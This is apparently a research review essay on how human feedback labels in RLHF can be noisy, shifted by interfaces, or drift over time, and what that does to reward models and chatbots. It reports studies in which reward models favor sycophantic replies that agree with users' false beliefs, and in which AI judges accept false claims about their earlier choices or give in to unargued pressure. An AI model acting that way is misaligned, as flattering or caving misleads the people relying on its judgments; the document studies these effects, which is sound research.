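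The attention checks are somewhat reassuring. Li and colleagues excluded eight of 108 people for failing at least one of three checks. The remaining 100 rated three clearly harmful prompts 92 on average and three clearly harmless ones 7. But people can pass three checks and still lose focus during a task that took a median of 65 minutes.

The Goldman Sachs pair gives better evidence. Only 5% of people scored those two prompts more than 30 points apart. Two random slider positions differ by that much about half the time, so at most about 10% of people could have been answering at random. On the reactor pair, 24% of people had large gaps. If the same share answered those prompts at random, they would explain only about 5 of those 24 percentage points, so pure carelessness can't be the main cause.

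Skimming is harder to rule out. Someone reading quickly can see that a question about executives' degrees is harmless but may miss what a prompt about boron levels is asking for. Technical prompts take more effort to read, so skimming could also produce the relationship with content. In PRISM, answers that merely repeated the question received high scores, which Ghafouri and colleagues attribute to people not reading the answers.

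### Disagreement between people and within one person

Developers more often notice that different people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why this happens in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged each pair of chatbot answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

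Zhang and colleagues read samples of these disagreements and identified ten causes. The most common was length, which played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, two answers to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Unclear requests played a part in about a fifth of cases, and errors in the answers played a part in 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than mistakes.

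This interpretation is more optimistic than that of Ghafouri and colleagues, but the two are compatible. Votes will split evenly if half the raters always prefer short answers and half always prefer long ones, but also if every rater is undecided. An obvious difference in length suggests a reason for the split, but only asking the same people again can show whether their preferences last.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked the same people to judge the same chatbot answers in two ways. Each of 33 graduate students scored answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, saw the same answers in pairs and chose the better one or neither. Together, the students judged 720 pairs.

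The preference implied by a student's scores matched that student's direct choice 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed when choosing directly between the same pair (59%). In most mismatches, the student expressed a preference in one format and none in the other. The preference reversed in about 12% of comparisons. The format also affected which pairs students disagreed on most, with little overlap between the most divisive pairs under scoring and under direct choice.

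Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things, which fits the evidence that people's preferences between bets can reverse when they price the bets instead of choosing between them. But the students never repeated a task in the same format, so some of the mismatches could be ordinary inconsistency rather than an effect of changing the format.

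## What altered labels do to the models trained on them

Random mistakes in labels largely cancel out across many raters, but errors that lean in the same direction do not. Those errors carry through to the reward model and to the chatbot trained with it.

### Random mistakes and shared pushes

Suppose 60% of raters truly prefer A, the balanced answer about Kanye, and 40% prefer B, the direct one. If a software fault reverses 30% of the clicks at random, A keeps 70% of its supporters and gains 30% of B's, so its share falls to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%. If the page instead recommends B, and 30% of raters follow the recommendation whatever they think, A gains none of B's supporters and its share falls to 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%.

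Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a share p gives a score gap of ln(p / (1 − p)). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses a standard idealized result to calculate how the gap affects the chatbot. Training multiplies the odds that the chatbot writes A rather than B by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier version. The last column below assumes that λ is 0.2 and that the chatbot wrote A and B equally often before training.

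| Labels | Share choosing A | Score gap, A minus B | Chatbot writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 60% | 0.41 | 88% |
| 30% reversed at random | 54% | 0.16 | 69% |
| 30% follow a suggestion of B | 42% | −0.32 | 17% |

Random reversals pull every share toward 50%, but they cannot put B ahead unless they affect more than half of the clicks. A suggestion to choose B can put it ahead with fewer changed clicks. If 60% of raters prefer A, B takes the lead once more than one rater in six follows the suggestion. If 90% prefer A, about 44% must follow it, so close preferences are the easiest to reverse.

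Hiring more raters helps only with random mistakes. With 100 raters, A's share typically varies by about five percentage points from one sample to the next, so random reversals would leave A behind about one time in five. With 10,000 raters, the variation shrinks to half a point and A almost always wins. With the suggestion, 100 raters would still put A ahead about one time in twenty, but 10,000 would almost certainly put the wrong answer ahead.

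A small change in the labels can produce a larger change in a model's answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained stress may favor more comforting answers. They have no data on whether this happens, but they calculate that if stress affected 20% of the labels and made those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall share would rise by three points. A rise from 50% to 53% creates a score gap of only 0.12, but with the penalty used in the table, the chatbot would write the comforting answer 65% of the time instead of 50%.

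Raters who share an employer and a workload may also make similar choices, which makes a push harder to measure. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the labels of people in the same group. Their labels are then about as informative as those of 48 independent raters, although the push is still three points.

### Reward models trained on swapped labels

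To test random labeling mistakes on real data, Wu took 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 comparisons that kept their original labels.

Swapping about 16% of the labels halved DeBERTa's average score gap between chosen and rejected answers, while Gemma's halved at about 33%. Accuracy, or how often the reward model scored the chosen answer higher, barely fell at first. For DeBERTa, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%. It reached chance only at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

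This is roughly what the arithmetic predicts, since random swaps shrink the gaps long before they change the order. A halved gap is also less serious than it sounds, because doubling every score would restore it without changing any ranking, and a developer could get a similar effect by weakening the penalty. The match with theory is not exact, though. A reward model that fitted every share perfectly would lose half of each gap by the time 25% of labels were swapped, so Gemma's 33% must partly reflect how it was trained. Wu suggests that larger models resist noise better.

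More worryingly, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently when trained with 10% of labels swapped than when trained on the original labels, although retraining alone would probably have changed some of those rankings. The correlation between an answer's score and its length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Labeling errors that don't favor longer answers can therefore still bias a reward model toward them, perhaps because length is easy to learn when the labels contain little information about quality.

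Wu also compared swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps to swapping the 30% with the largest. Swapping the small-gap pairs erased nearly all of what both reward models had learned, while swapping the large-gap pairs left most of it intact. DeBERTa changed its ranking on 40% of test pairs after the small-gap swaps and on 23% after the large-gap swaps.

If this result holds generally, it is worrying, because people with mixed feelings are the easiest to influence. It is also surprising, because choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal answers should do little harm. Wu's explanation, that a reward model learns much of what it knows from close calls, needs testing on other datasets. The experiment also reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas a real suggestion would change only some.

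In practice, accuracy would probably give even less warning than it did here. Wu's test labels were unaltered, but developers usually collect training and test labels through the same interface. If that interface nudges raters toward longer answers in both sets, a reward model that learns to favor longer answers will look more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues found a similar problem when they graded a model using labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

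### Choosing the best of many answers

A reward model can improve a chatbot's output without further training by choosing the highest-scoring of several answers. Wu used this method to test whether reward models trained on altered labels still chose good answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model chose from sets of one to 64 answers. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the chosen answers as the "gold" judge.

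Choosing answers with the undamaged reward model raised the judge's average score by 0.335. Choosing with the one trained on 50% swapped labels raised it by almost nothing, so a random pick would have done as well. Yet the damaged model's own scores for the chosen answers kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Even random scores would do this, because the highest of 64 draws tends to be higher than the highest of eight. A developer who watched only those scores could therefore have mistaken the rise for steady progress.

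The lack of any gain at 50% is unsurprising, since those labels contained no information about which answer was better. The results at lower rates depend on the judge, which was trained on the original labels and so treats any mistakes in them as correct. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. The reward models were also smaller than commercial ones, which typically have at least 7 billion parameters. They chose among finished answers, which is simpler than retraining a chatbot.

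Above all, the label swaps were artificial. Wu argues that labels in real datasets may be unstable enough to approach the rates at which the score gap halves. The choice-blindness study does not establish this, because its swaps left the recorded labels intact. The 56% agreement does not establish it either, since two people can disagree about an answer and both report their preferences accurately.

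Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied systematic errors. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief. For questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer, they produced 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The replies that agreed scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

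When the scores favored agreeing with the user's mistake, choosing from a larger set of replies made the winning reply more likely to agree, and when they favored disagreeing, it made agreement less likely. Shapira and colleagues also prove that the size of the effect depends on how mixed the chatbot's replies are before selection. If the chatbot never agrees with a particular mistake, choosing among its replies cannot make agreement more likely.

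These experiments show what happens once replies that agree with the user score higher, but the way raters were asked may not be the cause. Raters may hold the same false belief, or the reward model may fail to recognize the correct fact. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the procedure is partly responsible. They expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, as in PRISM, because people favor replies that repeat their own mistakes. A developer could test this by having both the prompt's author and a stranger rate the same replies.

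### Training on labels that an interface shifted

In a few studies, researchers trained models on labels altered by a real change of interface. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither, and randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task. One version asked about hate speech and offensive language on the same screen. Two asked the questions on separate screens, in different orders. The last two had people answer one question for all their tweets and then go through the tweets again for the other.

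Kern and colleagues had people label tweets as offensive and as hate speech, using different versions of the labeling task. People called 51.6% of the tweets offensive when both questions were on the same screen, and 59.0% when they judged offensiveness for all their tweets before turning to hate speech. The share labeled as hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across versions. The researchers then trained a separate set of BERT language models on the labels from each version.

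They measured agreement between versions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For offensive language, the average figures work out as follows:

| Versions compared | Agreement between people's labels | Agreement between trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions that separated the questions | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| The single-screen version and another version | 0.65 | 0.71 |

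The models agreed with each other more than the labels did, as we would expect if training averaged out random mistakes. But the improvement was much smaller when one of the models had been trained on the single-screen labels. Those labels seem to have been shifted in a consistent direction, which training did not average out.

Different people labeled the tweets in each version, so some of the difference between models comes from the raters rather than the layout. Comparing two groups who used the same layout would have shown how much. Kern and colleagues found that models did no better on labels from the version they were trained on than on labels from other versions, which suggests that the models learned nothing very distinctive from most layouts.

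For offensive language, the models trained on single-screen labels were the least accurate, at 77% compared with 79% to 80% for the others. The test combined labels from all five versions, and the other four had higher rates of "offensive" labels, so a model trained on single-screen labels was likely to fit the test less well even if those labels were no worse. Kern and colleagues conclude that no version was clearly best and recommend using a mixture.

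Replacing people with AI raters would not remove the problem. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the same tweets under 12 versions of the task. Each model mostly repeated its own labels when the task stayed the same, but the estimated shares of hate speech and offensive language typically varied by nearly six percentage points across versions, compared with about three for people. The comparison with people is rough because the models' versions also differed in other ways, such as whether they saw tweets one at a time or in batches of six.

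The driving game used by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues is closer to RLHF, since people compared two stretches of driving and the researchers trained a reward function on their choices. They had taught everyone the true point values, so they could check whether the learned rewards led to good driving. They compared the question "Which path do you prefer?" with wordings that directed people toward immediate outcomes or good decision-making.

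Changing the question can improve a model as well as damage it. Both new wordings produced rewards that led to near-perfect driving more often, provided that the learning method assumed people judged in the way the question encouraged. However, only the wording about immediate outcomes changed the answers significantly, and each group had just nine people.

Answers that fit a formula better do not always train a better model. In another experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to compare paths by adding up the points collected. The trained people's choices matched the formula for that method much more closely, but the rewards learned from them led to worse driving than rewards learned from untrained people's choices. The researchers attribute this to the formula, which can leave the true point values undetermined even when it predicts people's choices well.

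### When suggestions improve the model

Suggesting labels to annotators can also make their labels more accurate, if the suggestions push them toward the right answer. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) had 21 students decide whether tweets supported, opposed or merely mentioned government measures, or were unrelated to them. Two of the three groups received suggestions from a model trained on 200 expert-labeled tweets. On tweets that the experts had also labeled, students without suggestions agreed with the experts 71% of the time, compared with 91% for students who received that model's suggestions throughout.

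Beck and colleagues then trained new models on each group's labels. The models trained on labels from students who had seen suggestions predicted the experts' labels better than the models trained on unaided labels. The test favored the suggestions because they came from a model trained on the same 200 expert labels. On the expert-labeled tweets shown to students as a check, 97% of the suggestions matched the experts' labels. Following the suggestions was therefore a good strategy, but it would not be for a question of personal taste.

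Developers can correct for some of a suggestion's influence on raters if they know its direction. In image labeling, *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023) found that proposing a category raised the chance that people chose it from about 74% to 79% in one dataset and from 73% to 78% in another. A statistical correction removed 46% of the increase in the first and 65% in the second. A developer could estimate the influence on ratings of chatbot answers by hiding the suggestion from a random group of raters.

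### Several rounds of training

A developer who repeats the process may create a feedback loop. The current chatbot writes the answers, raters get used to them, and the next chatbot learns from the raters' choices. A small model shows when this loop would matter.

Let m be the share of the chatbot's answers that are balanced rather than direct, and h the share of raters who choose a balanced answer when they see one of each. Let h* be the share who would choose it if the chatbot had not influenced them. In each round:

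new h = (1 − a) × h* + a × m

new m / (1 − new m) = (new h / (1 − new h))^k

The number *a* measures how far raters' choices follow what they have been seeing. The number *k* measures how strongly training exaggerates a majority, and equals 1/λ in the earlier formula. The model assumes that there are enough raters for chance to be negligible, that the reward model fits their choices exactly, and that each round of training starts again from a chatbot that writes both kinds of answer equally often.

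Suppose uninfluenced raters are evenly divided, k is 5, and the chatbot happens to start with 55% balanced answers:

| Round | Balanced answers if a = 0.1 | Balanced answers if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 52% | 57% |
| 2 | 51% | 61% |
| 3 | 51% | 66% |
| 5 | 50% | 79% |
| 10 | 50% | 93% |

Near an even split, each round multiplies the chatbot's lean by a × k. When the product is 0.5, the lean halves each round and disappears. When it is 1.5, the lean grows until the chatbot gives balanced answers about 94% of the time. By then, the share of raters choosing the balanced answer has risen only from 50% to 63%. A developer could easily miss that shift in the raters while the chatbot's answers became almost uniform.

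By then, only about 12% of randomly drawn pairs would contain one answer of each kind, so the model would have few chances to learn that some raters still wanted directness.

Stronger influence can also preserve a ranking that most people would reject. Suppose 60% of uninfluenced raters prefer balance, a is 0.5, and the chatbot starts with only 10% balanced answers. Raters get used to directness, and the share of balanced answers falls to about 2% and stays there. If raters instead tire of whichever style is common, a is negative and the chatbot swings between the two styles. The swings grow if the effect is strong enough.

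A chatbot's answers can become more uniform without any change in its raters, so increasing uniformity is not evidence that the raters have adapted. If each round continues from the latest chatbot instead of starting again, a steady 60% majority with k at 5 and a at zero produces 88% balanced answers after one round and 98% after two.

Beck and colleagues gave one group of students suggestions from models retrained on each student's own labels. The students accepted 68% of suggestions in the first round and 69% in the second, when the retrained models took over. The study found no general sign of a growing bias, although individual students diverged. This is weak evidence about chatbots because it comes from six students and a task with fairly clear answers.

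*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeats the full cycle of labeling and training, but uses a large reward model instead of human raters. The reward model's preferences cannot change in response to the outputs it labels, so a is zero by design. Wu did not test repeated rounds, but cites research by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2025) on how feedback loops between people and AI alter perceptual, emotional and social judgments.

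A developer could estimate a without training a series of chatbots. They could randomly assign some raters to see 80% balanced answers for several weeks and others to see 20%, then compare the two groups' choices on the same new pairs. If 56% of the first group and 50% of the second chose the balanced answer, a would be 0.06 / 0.60, or 0.1. With k at 5, an a of 0.1 would be too small for the lean to keep growing, but it would keep growing if the penalty were one-third as strong, which would raise k to 15.

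## Whether human feedback can still be read as evidence of values

A label can be useful even if it is a poor measure of any preference the rater already had. Jurors usually have no view of a case before the trial, and people don't consider their verdict less valid for that reason. Whether a label is good evidence depends partly on what the developer wants to learn from it, and researchers disagree about that goal as well as about the psychology of labeling.

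### Checking labels before combining them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They would drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, redesign tasks in which raters construct preferences on the spot, and fix the labeling page or screen the raters when the measurement goes wrong. They would train on what they call genuine preferences, using methods that preserve disagreement. In their view, a genuine preference tends to last, stay the same when the question is reworded, fit the person's related attitudes and predict their choices.

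The main reply comes from random-utility models, such as Bradley-Terry, in which the value a person sees in an option varies between occasions. On this view, a rater whose choices vary can still have a weak preference worth training on. Ghafouri and colleagues often accept this reading, but not when the rater has no view or when the wording causes the variation.

Repeated questions can help identify people with no view. If 30 raters in 100 always choose the direct answer and the other 70 choose at random, the direct answer gets about 65% of the votes, the same as if every rater had a 65% chance of choosing it. But when the raters judge the same pair again, their answers match 65% of the time in the first case and only 54.5% of the time in the second (0.65² + 0.35²). However, repeats cannot distinguish a rater who is evenly torn from one who has no view, because both choose each answer half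 the time.

The problem of wording is harder. A developer can add a term, b, for the push that the page gives toward the balanced answer:

log-odds of choosing the balanced answer = (r₁ − r₂) + b

The developer has to vary the page to estimate b. Suppose the balanced answer is chosen 75% of the time when it appears on the left and 60% of the time when it appears on the right. The log-odds are 1.10 and 0.41, and their midpoint is 0.75, which corresponds to a share of 68%. The midpoint is a sensible estimate because there is no reason to treat either side of the screen as the correct one.

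Now suppose the 75% came from asking which answer is more helpful and the 60% from asking which is more honest. The midpoint has no particular meaning, because these are different questions. The developer has to decide which one to ask and can't use a noise model to make that decision.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply to defenders of richer noise models that different kinds of response need different treatment, and that the errors in their data lean toward permissive judgments. The first argument is stronger, because their measure of inconsistency partly reflects how strict raters are, which weakens the second. But it is hard to tell which kind of response a given click represents, and they leave open whether filtering or weighting labels by these checks would improve a reward model. Their position is therefore more convincing as advice on collecting labels than as a reason to delete existing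 ones.

### Helping people form a view

If people have no settled preference, a developer could help them form one. This idea comes from surveys that ask people to put a price on things nobody sells, such as clean air. In 1989, a United States court gave such surveys equal standing with estimates based on behavior when officials assess damage to natural resources, so a great deal of money could depend on them.

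*Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) argues that people can care strongly about a wilderness without having a dollar value for it in mind. It describes a study that asked people how many times worse a death from a given cause was than a standard loss to society, which was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. The average multipliers for a death caused by alcohol were 0.91 and 0.89, and across 34 causes of death the two groups' averages correlated at 0.94. People evidently had consistent views about which deaths were worse, but the dollar values their answers implied differed by a factor of about 100.

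A similar problem appeared when Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch asked Toronto residents what they would pay to maintain fishing by cleaning up lakes. They said they would pay almost as much for the lakes in one small area of Ontario as for all the lakes in the province.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that a survey should work as a kind of tutorial that helps people form their values while eliciting them. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff has also argued for helping people who have not formed a clear view work out what they want. For the Kanye task, a developer could first ask raters what matters to them in an answer, such as fairness, accuracy or directness. Raters would then judge each answer on those qualities, say how much each quality counts, see which answer their judgments favor, and revise anything that looked wrong.

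This approach needs some standard other than a match with an earlier preference. Gregory and colleagues propose judging the procedure by whether it covers the aspects of value that matter to people, produces few refusals and excludes irrelevant considerations. For instance, people may want to pay less to restore a habitat if a company they detest caused the damage, but blame may be legally irrelevant to what the habitat is worth.

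In labeling, someone has to decide what counts as irrelevant. A developer might exclude length to stop raters from rewarding long answers, although some users want short ones. Someone also has to choose the list of qualities, and a list that includes "avoids taking sides" but omits "answers the question" would help raters build a preference for balance. A careful procedure can therefore produce firm, well-reasoned labels that still depend on who designed it.

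A developer could test for this by having two teams design procedures separately and randomly assigning raters to each. If both procedures led to the same ranking, the designers' choices probably mattered little. If the rankings differed, the developer would have to defend one procedure openly, because the raters' answers would not show which one to use. Gregory and colleagues apply a similar test to existing surveys when they argue that a measure is valid only if factors that should be irrelevant don't change its results.

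### Three roles for a rater

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment by answering as the designers would if they had time. They can give evidence about something the designers want to find out, such as the right dose of a medicine or whether a community finds a word offensive. Or they can exercise authority, so that the designers have reason to follow their decision because of who the raters are, even if the designers disagree with it. Coyne compares raters with authority to a small legislature. They would have to be a random or representative group, and the designers would probably have to consent to the arrangement.

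Ouyang and colleagues used raters to extend the researchers' own judgment, writing the instructions and answering questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Moving raters toward the researchers' view does no harm here, and if the change lasts, the raters get better at the job. The harmful influences are those the researchers did not choose, such as a model's suggestions or a standard that drifts over several weeks. The researchers can detect these by labeling some of the same pairs themselves without seeing the model's suggestions.

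When raters judge factual questions, a shared influence can make each rater more accurate but their majority vote less accurate. If five raters work independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. If all five instead follow a model that is right 80% of the time, each rater improves, but the majority is right only 80% of the time. With 25 raters, the majority would be right 98% of the time if they worked independently, but still only 80% if they all followed the model.

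Labels can be poor evidence of a community's views for a different reason. Raters may be typical of the public when they are hired, but several months of comparing chatbot answers could change what they like. Their labels would then still reflect their own preferences accurately, but would no longer be good evidence of other people's. Developers could limit this by regularly bringing in new raters. Forcing everyone to choose also hides how many people in the community have no view on a question.

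Preferences formed during the task are least troubling when raters have the authority to decide. Legislators and jurors are supposed to make up their minds after hearing the arguments, and raters could do the same. But the developer must not steer the result through the wording or layout, because then the decision would be partly the developer's. Coyne warns that a company could advertise its raters' independence while keeping most of the control, which would appear to shift some of the responsibility for harm away from the company. Random clicks by people with no opinion would also be a poor basis for claiming that the public had decided something.

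Many instructions leave the rater's role unclear. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could take this to mean company policy, community standards or their own view. The less clear the role, the more small cues on the page can affect how raters understand it. For example, raters may understand their role differently when asked which answer "best fits company policy" than when asked what the system should be allowed to produce.

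Coyne recommends different procedures for different qualities. The designers' judgment may be enough for the chatbot's tone, while medical accuracy requires evidence and political controversies require representative authority. Using several procedures would cost more, and the developer would still have to decide how much each quality should count.

### Changing the answers on purpose

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted people's choices in their driving game to fit the rule that a learning algorithm assumed. That rule was either to add up the points so far or to judge how good the decisions were.

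They tried three methods. Some people saw the relevant totals beside each path, with no instruction to use them. Others learned to calculate the totals and practiced on 18 pairs, with feedback on 12 of them. A third set of people saw only a different question. The researchers also tested whether training carried over to a new game, in which a spaceship crosses a map with different point values. They then counted how often people's choices matched the rule:

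| What changed | People per group | "Points so far": control group and influenced group | "Best decisions": control group and influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals on the screen | 39 to 43 | 49% and 75% | 56% and 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% and 76% | 69% and 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60% and 86% | 73% and 73% |
| Wording of the question | 9 | 55% and 65% | 70% and 69% |

Information and training had large effects, while wording had a smaller and less reliable effect. In the control groups, choices usually matched the decision rule more often than the points rule, so there was less room to push people toward the decision rule. Training in the decision rule may have failed to carry over because it was tiring. People who received it found it harder to stay focused than people who had learned to add up points.

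Wording can also influence people in unintended ways. In a version of the driving game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider both the points collected and where the vehicle ended up. The question significantly moved choices toward the rule about good decisions, but not toward the rule the researchers intended.

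The researchers maintain that these methods did not change people's underlying reward, meaning the value they place on each outcome, but they mostly assumed this. The point values came from the rules of the game, not the participants' own tastes, so the methods had little personal preference to alter.

They did test one alternative explanation, that the methods simply taught people the point values better. If so, people's choices should have fitted both rules better. In most cases, the choices fitted the intended rule best, which suggests that better knowledge of the game was not the main cause. This comparison cannot detect a change in how much someone cares about an outcome.

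A survey after the task also asked about the game, for example what happens when the vehicle hits a sheep. But the researchers excluded people who did badly on it, so the results probably leave out anyone who had become confused about the rules. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned the rule about decisions, so that training may also have improved people's understanding of the game.

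The best sign that people's preferences survived is that many did not fully agree with what they had learned. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained to add up points rated their agreement with that rule 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for people trained in the rule about decisions. The first group followed a rule they only partly accepted, which looks like a response shift, though nobody tested them later without the instructions.

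The page also asked the trained participants "which path has the highest score so far?" or which had the highest possible final score, instead of which path they preferred. An algorithm can still learn about the game from these answers because the researchers know how they relate to the points. For chatbot answers, nobody has a list of true values to check the labels against. A developer who trained raters to follow a rule would get more orderly labels but could not easily tell whether they reflected the raters' values or the rule.

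### What the usual remedies fix

Developers can take several precautions, but each one deals with only part of the problem.

Asking for a rater's own answer first protects it from suggestions that appear later. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) used this order to collect over 120,000 comparisons of computer-generated speech in ten Indian languages from more than 1,900 raters. Raters first chose the better recording overall, and the software locked that choice before showing them six detailed criteria, such as clarity and liveliness.

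The overall choice could still influence the detailed ratings. A program trained on the detailed ratings predicted the overall choice 86% of the time in languages it had not been trained on. Anand and colleagues take this as a sign that raters apply stable criteria. It could also mean that raters who had already chosen a recording then rated it highly on everything. Judging the separate qualities first, as Gregory and colleagues would prefer, avoids that problem, but the list of qualities can then affect the overall choice. Randomly assigning raters to each order would show how much the order matters.

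Locking each answer before showing the model's recommendation doesn't stop raters from learning from one item to the next. A rater who sees a recommendation after every comparison may come to share the model's standards, and the next answer they lock would reflect those standards. A developer therefore needs some raters who never see the recommendations.

**Allowing people to abstain** keeps some non-attitudes out of the data. The speech project let raters answer "both good" or "both bad", which helps those who see little difference but gives no separate option to those who cannot judge.

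A low rate of abstention does not prove that people have preferences. In the driving game's training experiment, people in the control group answered "can't tell" for 27 of 500 pairs, compared with 3 of 500 among people trained to add up points. Adding up points made the question easier to answer, whatever people preferred. People may also refuse to answer questions about things they care about a great deal. Gregory and colleagues cite a study in which 35% of people would not name a price for cleaner air or said they would pay nothing, although they valued it highly on other scales. Asking people why they abstained would help distinguish those who have no view from those who object to the question.

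Hidden repeats reveal unsteady answers with little extra work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of items rather than all of them. In a project with 10,000 comparisons, 200 repeats would add 2% to the work. If 80% of those answers matched, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points. But repeats don't detect bias that stays the same, or raters who consistently interpret a word such as "helpful" in a way the developer didn't intend. Interviews with raters could find such misunderstandings, as could checking for groups who answer most questions alike but differ on one.

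Varying the wording or layout at random shows whether the procedure affects the answers. The developer can reasonably average the results when the difference between versions should not matter, such as which answer is on the left, but has to choose between wordings that mean different things. Averaging also cannot remove a bias that all the versions share.

None of these precautions prevents raters from changing as they work. Repeats spaced weeks apart might reveal a change, but they could not show that the labeling caused it.

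### Replacing raters with AI judges

AI judges do not get tired or bored, and they cost much less than people. In one common method, the developer writes a set of principles and a language model decides which answer fits them better. Coyne regards this as a mixture of roles, because the model extends the judgment of the designers who chose the principles and also interprets those principles using what it learned from human text. If a representative group wrote the principles instead, the model would extend that group's judgment.

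Wu tested whether AI judges stand by their choices, using fifteen models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each model compared 200 pairs of chatbot answers and explained its choices. The experimenter then calmly told the model that it had preferred the answer it had rejected, and asked what made that answer stronger. In a control condition, the experimenter used the same wording but named the answer the model had chosen.

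Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. These rates can't be fairly compared with the results for human raters, who pointed out only 9% of swaps. The models still had access to their earlier choice and reasons, while the people saw only the swapped answer.

Wu then had the models make their first choice by giving only a letter, without reasons. The letter stayed in the conversation, so the models could still check it. Even so, four of the fifteen accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model accepted it less often, and six still noticed nearly every mistake. Some models seem to rely on their written reasons, while others can notice the mistake from the letter alone or by rereading the answers.

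Open pressure had a much larger effect. The experimenter correctly named the model's choice but called the other answer much better and suggested that the model reconsider. The typical model gave in 91% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models and excludes the first two, for which a coding error had combined the pressure with a false claim about the model's choice.

It can be reasonable to change a choice after hearing another person's opinion, since that opinion can be a reason to look again. But the experimenter offered no argument, and the models changed their choices on almost every pair, so they were probably not responding to the quality of the answers. Wu also found that models accepted false claims more often when their original choice was "weak". Wu counted a choice as weak if it disagreed with the human label in the dataset. The term is misleading because a model could disagree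 with that label and still be quite confident.

The test included small and older models, such as GPT-4o-mini, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones. An ordinary AI judge gives its verdict once, without anyone challenging it, so the pressure result matters most for systems in which a judge sees other opinions, such as a user's complaint or another model's verdict. A developer could avoid much of the problem by hiding those opinions until the judge has answered.

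Even a perfectly consistent AI judge would not solve the main difficulty, because its preferences are evidence about the public's only if someone has compared the two. It could still help extend the designers' judgment or check facts. Reiter and colleagues found that the design of a labeling task affects models' answers too.

### A test for a real labeling project

A company that employs raters for several weeks could use the Solomon four-group design to find out whether the work changes them. The treatment would be three weeks of labeling under instructions that favor balanced answers. The company would randomly assign people to four groups: one takes a first test and then labels, one only takes the first test, one only labels, and one does neither.

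A month after the labeling ends, everyone compares the same 40 new pairs of chatbot answers, each with one balanced answer and one direct one. Half the people in each group, chosen at random, use the project's labeling page with its usual instructions. The others use a plain page from a separate organization that asks only which answer they would rather receive.

The table shows invented results for the share of balanced answers people choose. The last two columns give two possible outcomes on the plain page.

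| Group | Project's page | Plain page if only answers shifted | Plain page if the change lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test and labeling | 68% | 51% | 58% |
| First test only | 61% | 51% | 51% |
| Labeling only | 67% | 50% | 57% |
| Neither | 60% | 50% | 50% |

People who did neither choose balanced answers 60% of the time on the project's page and 50% of the time on the plain page. The project's page therefore raises that rate by 10 percentage points among people with no experience of the work. The increase could be a response shift or a preference they formed while reading the instructions, but labeling cannot have caused it.

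On the project's page, people who only labeled choose balanced answers 7 percentage points more often than people who did neither. This difference alone doesn't show that their preferences changed, because three weeks of work may have taught them what the company wants. The plain page helps separate these explanations. If the difference disappears there (50% in both groups), the labelers have learned how to answer on the project's page. If it remains (57% compared with 50%), the change has carried over to a setting where nobody is asking for balance.

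In this example, the first test itself raises the share by 1 point, whether or not people go on to label. If it had raised the share much more among people who labeled, the first test would have made them more sensitive to labeling, and a simple before-and-after study would have exaggerated the effect of labeling.

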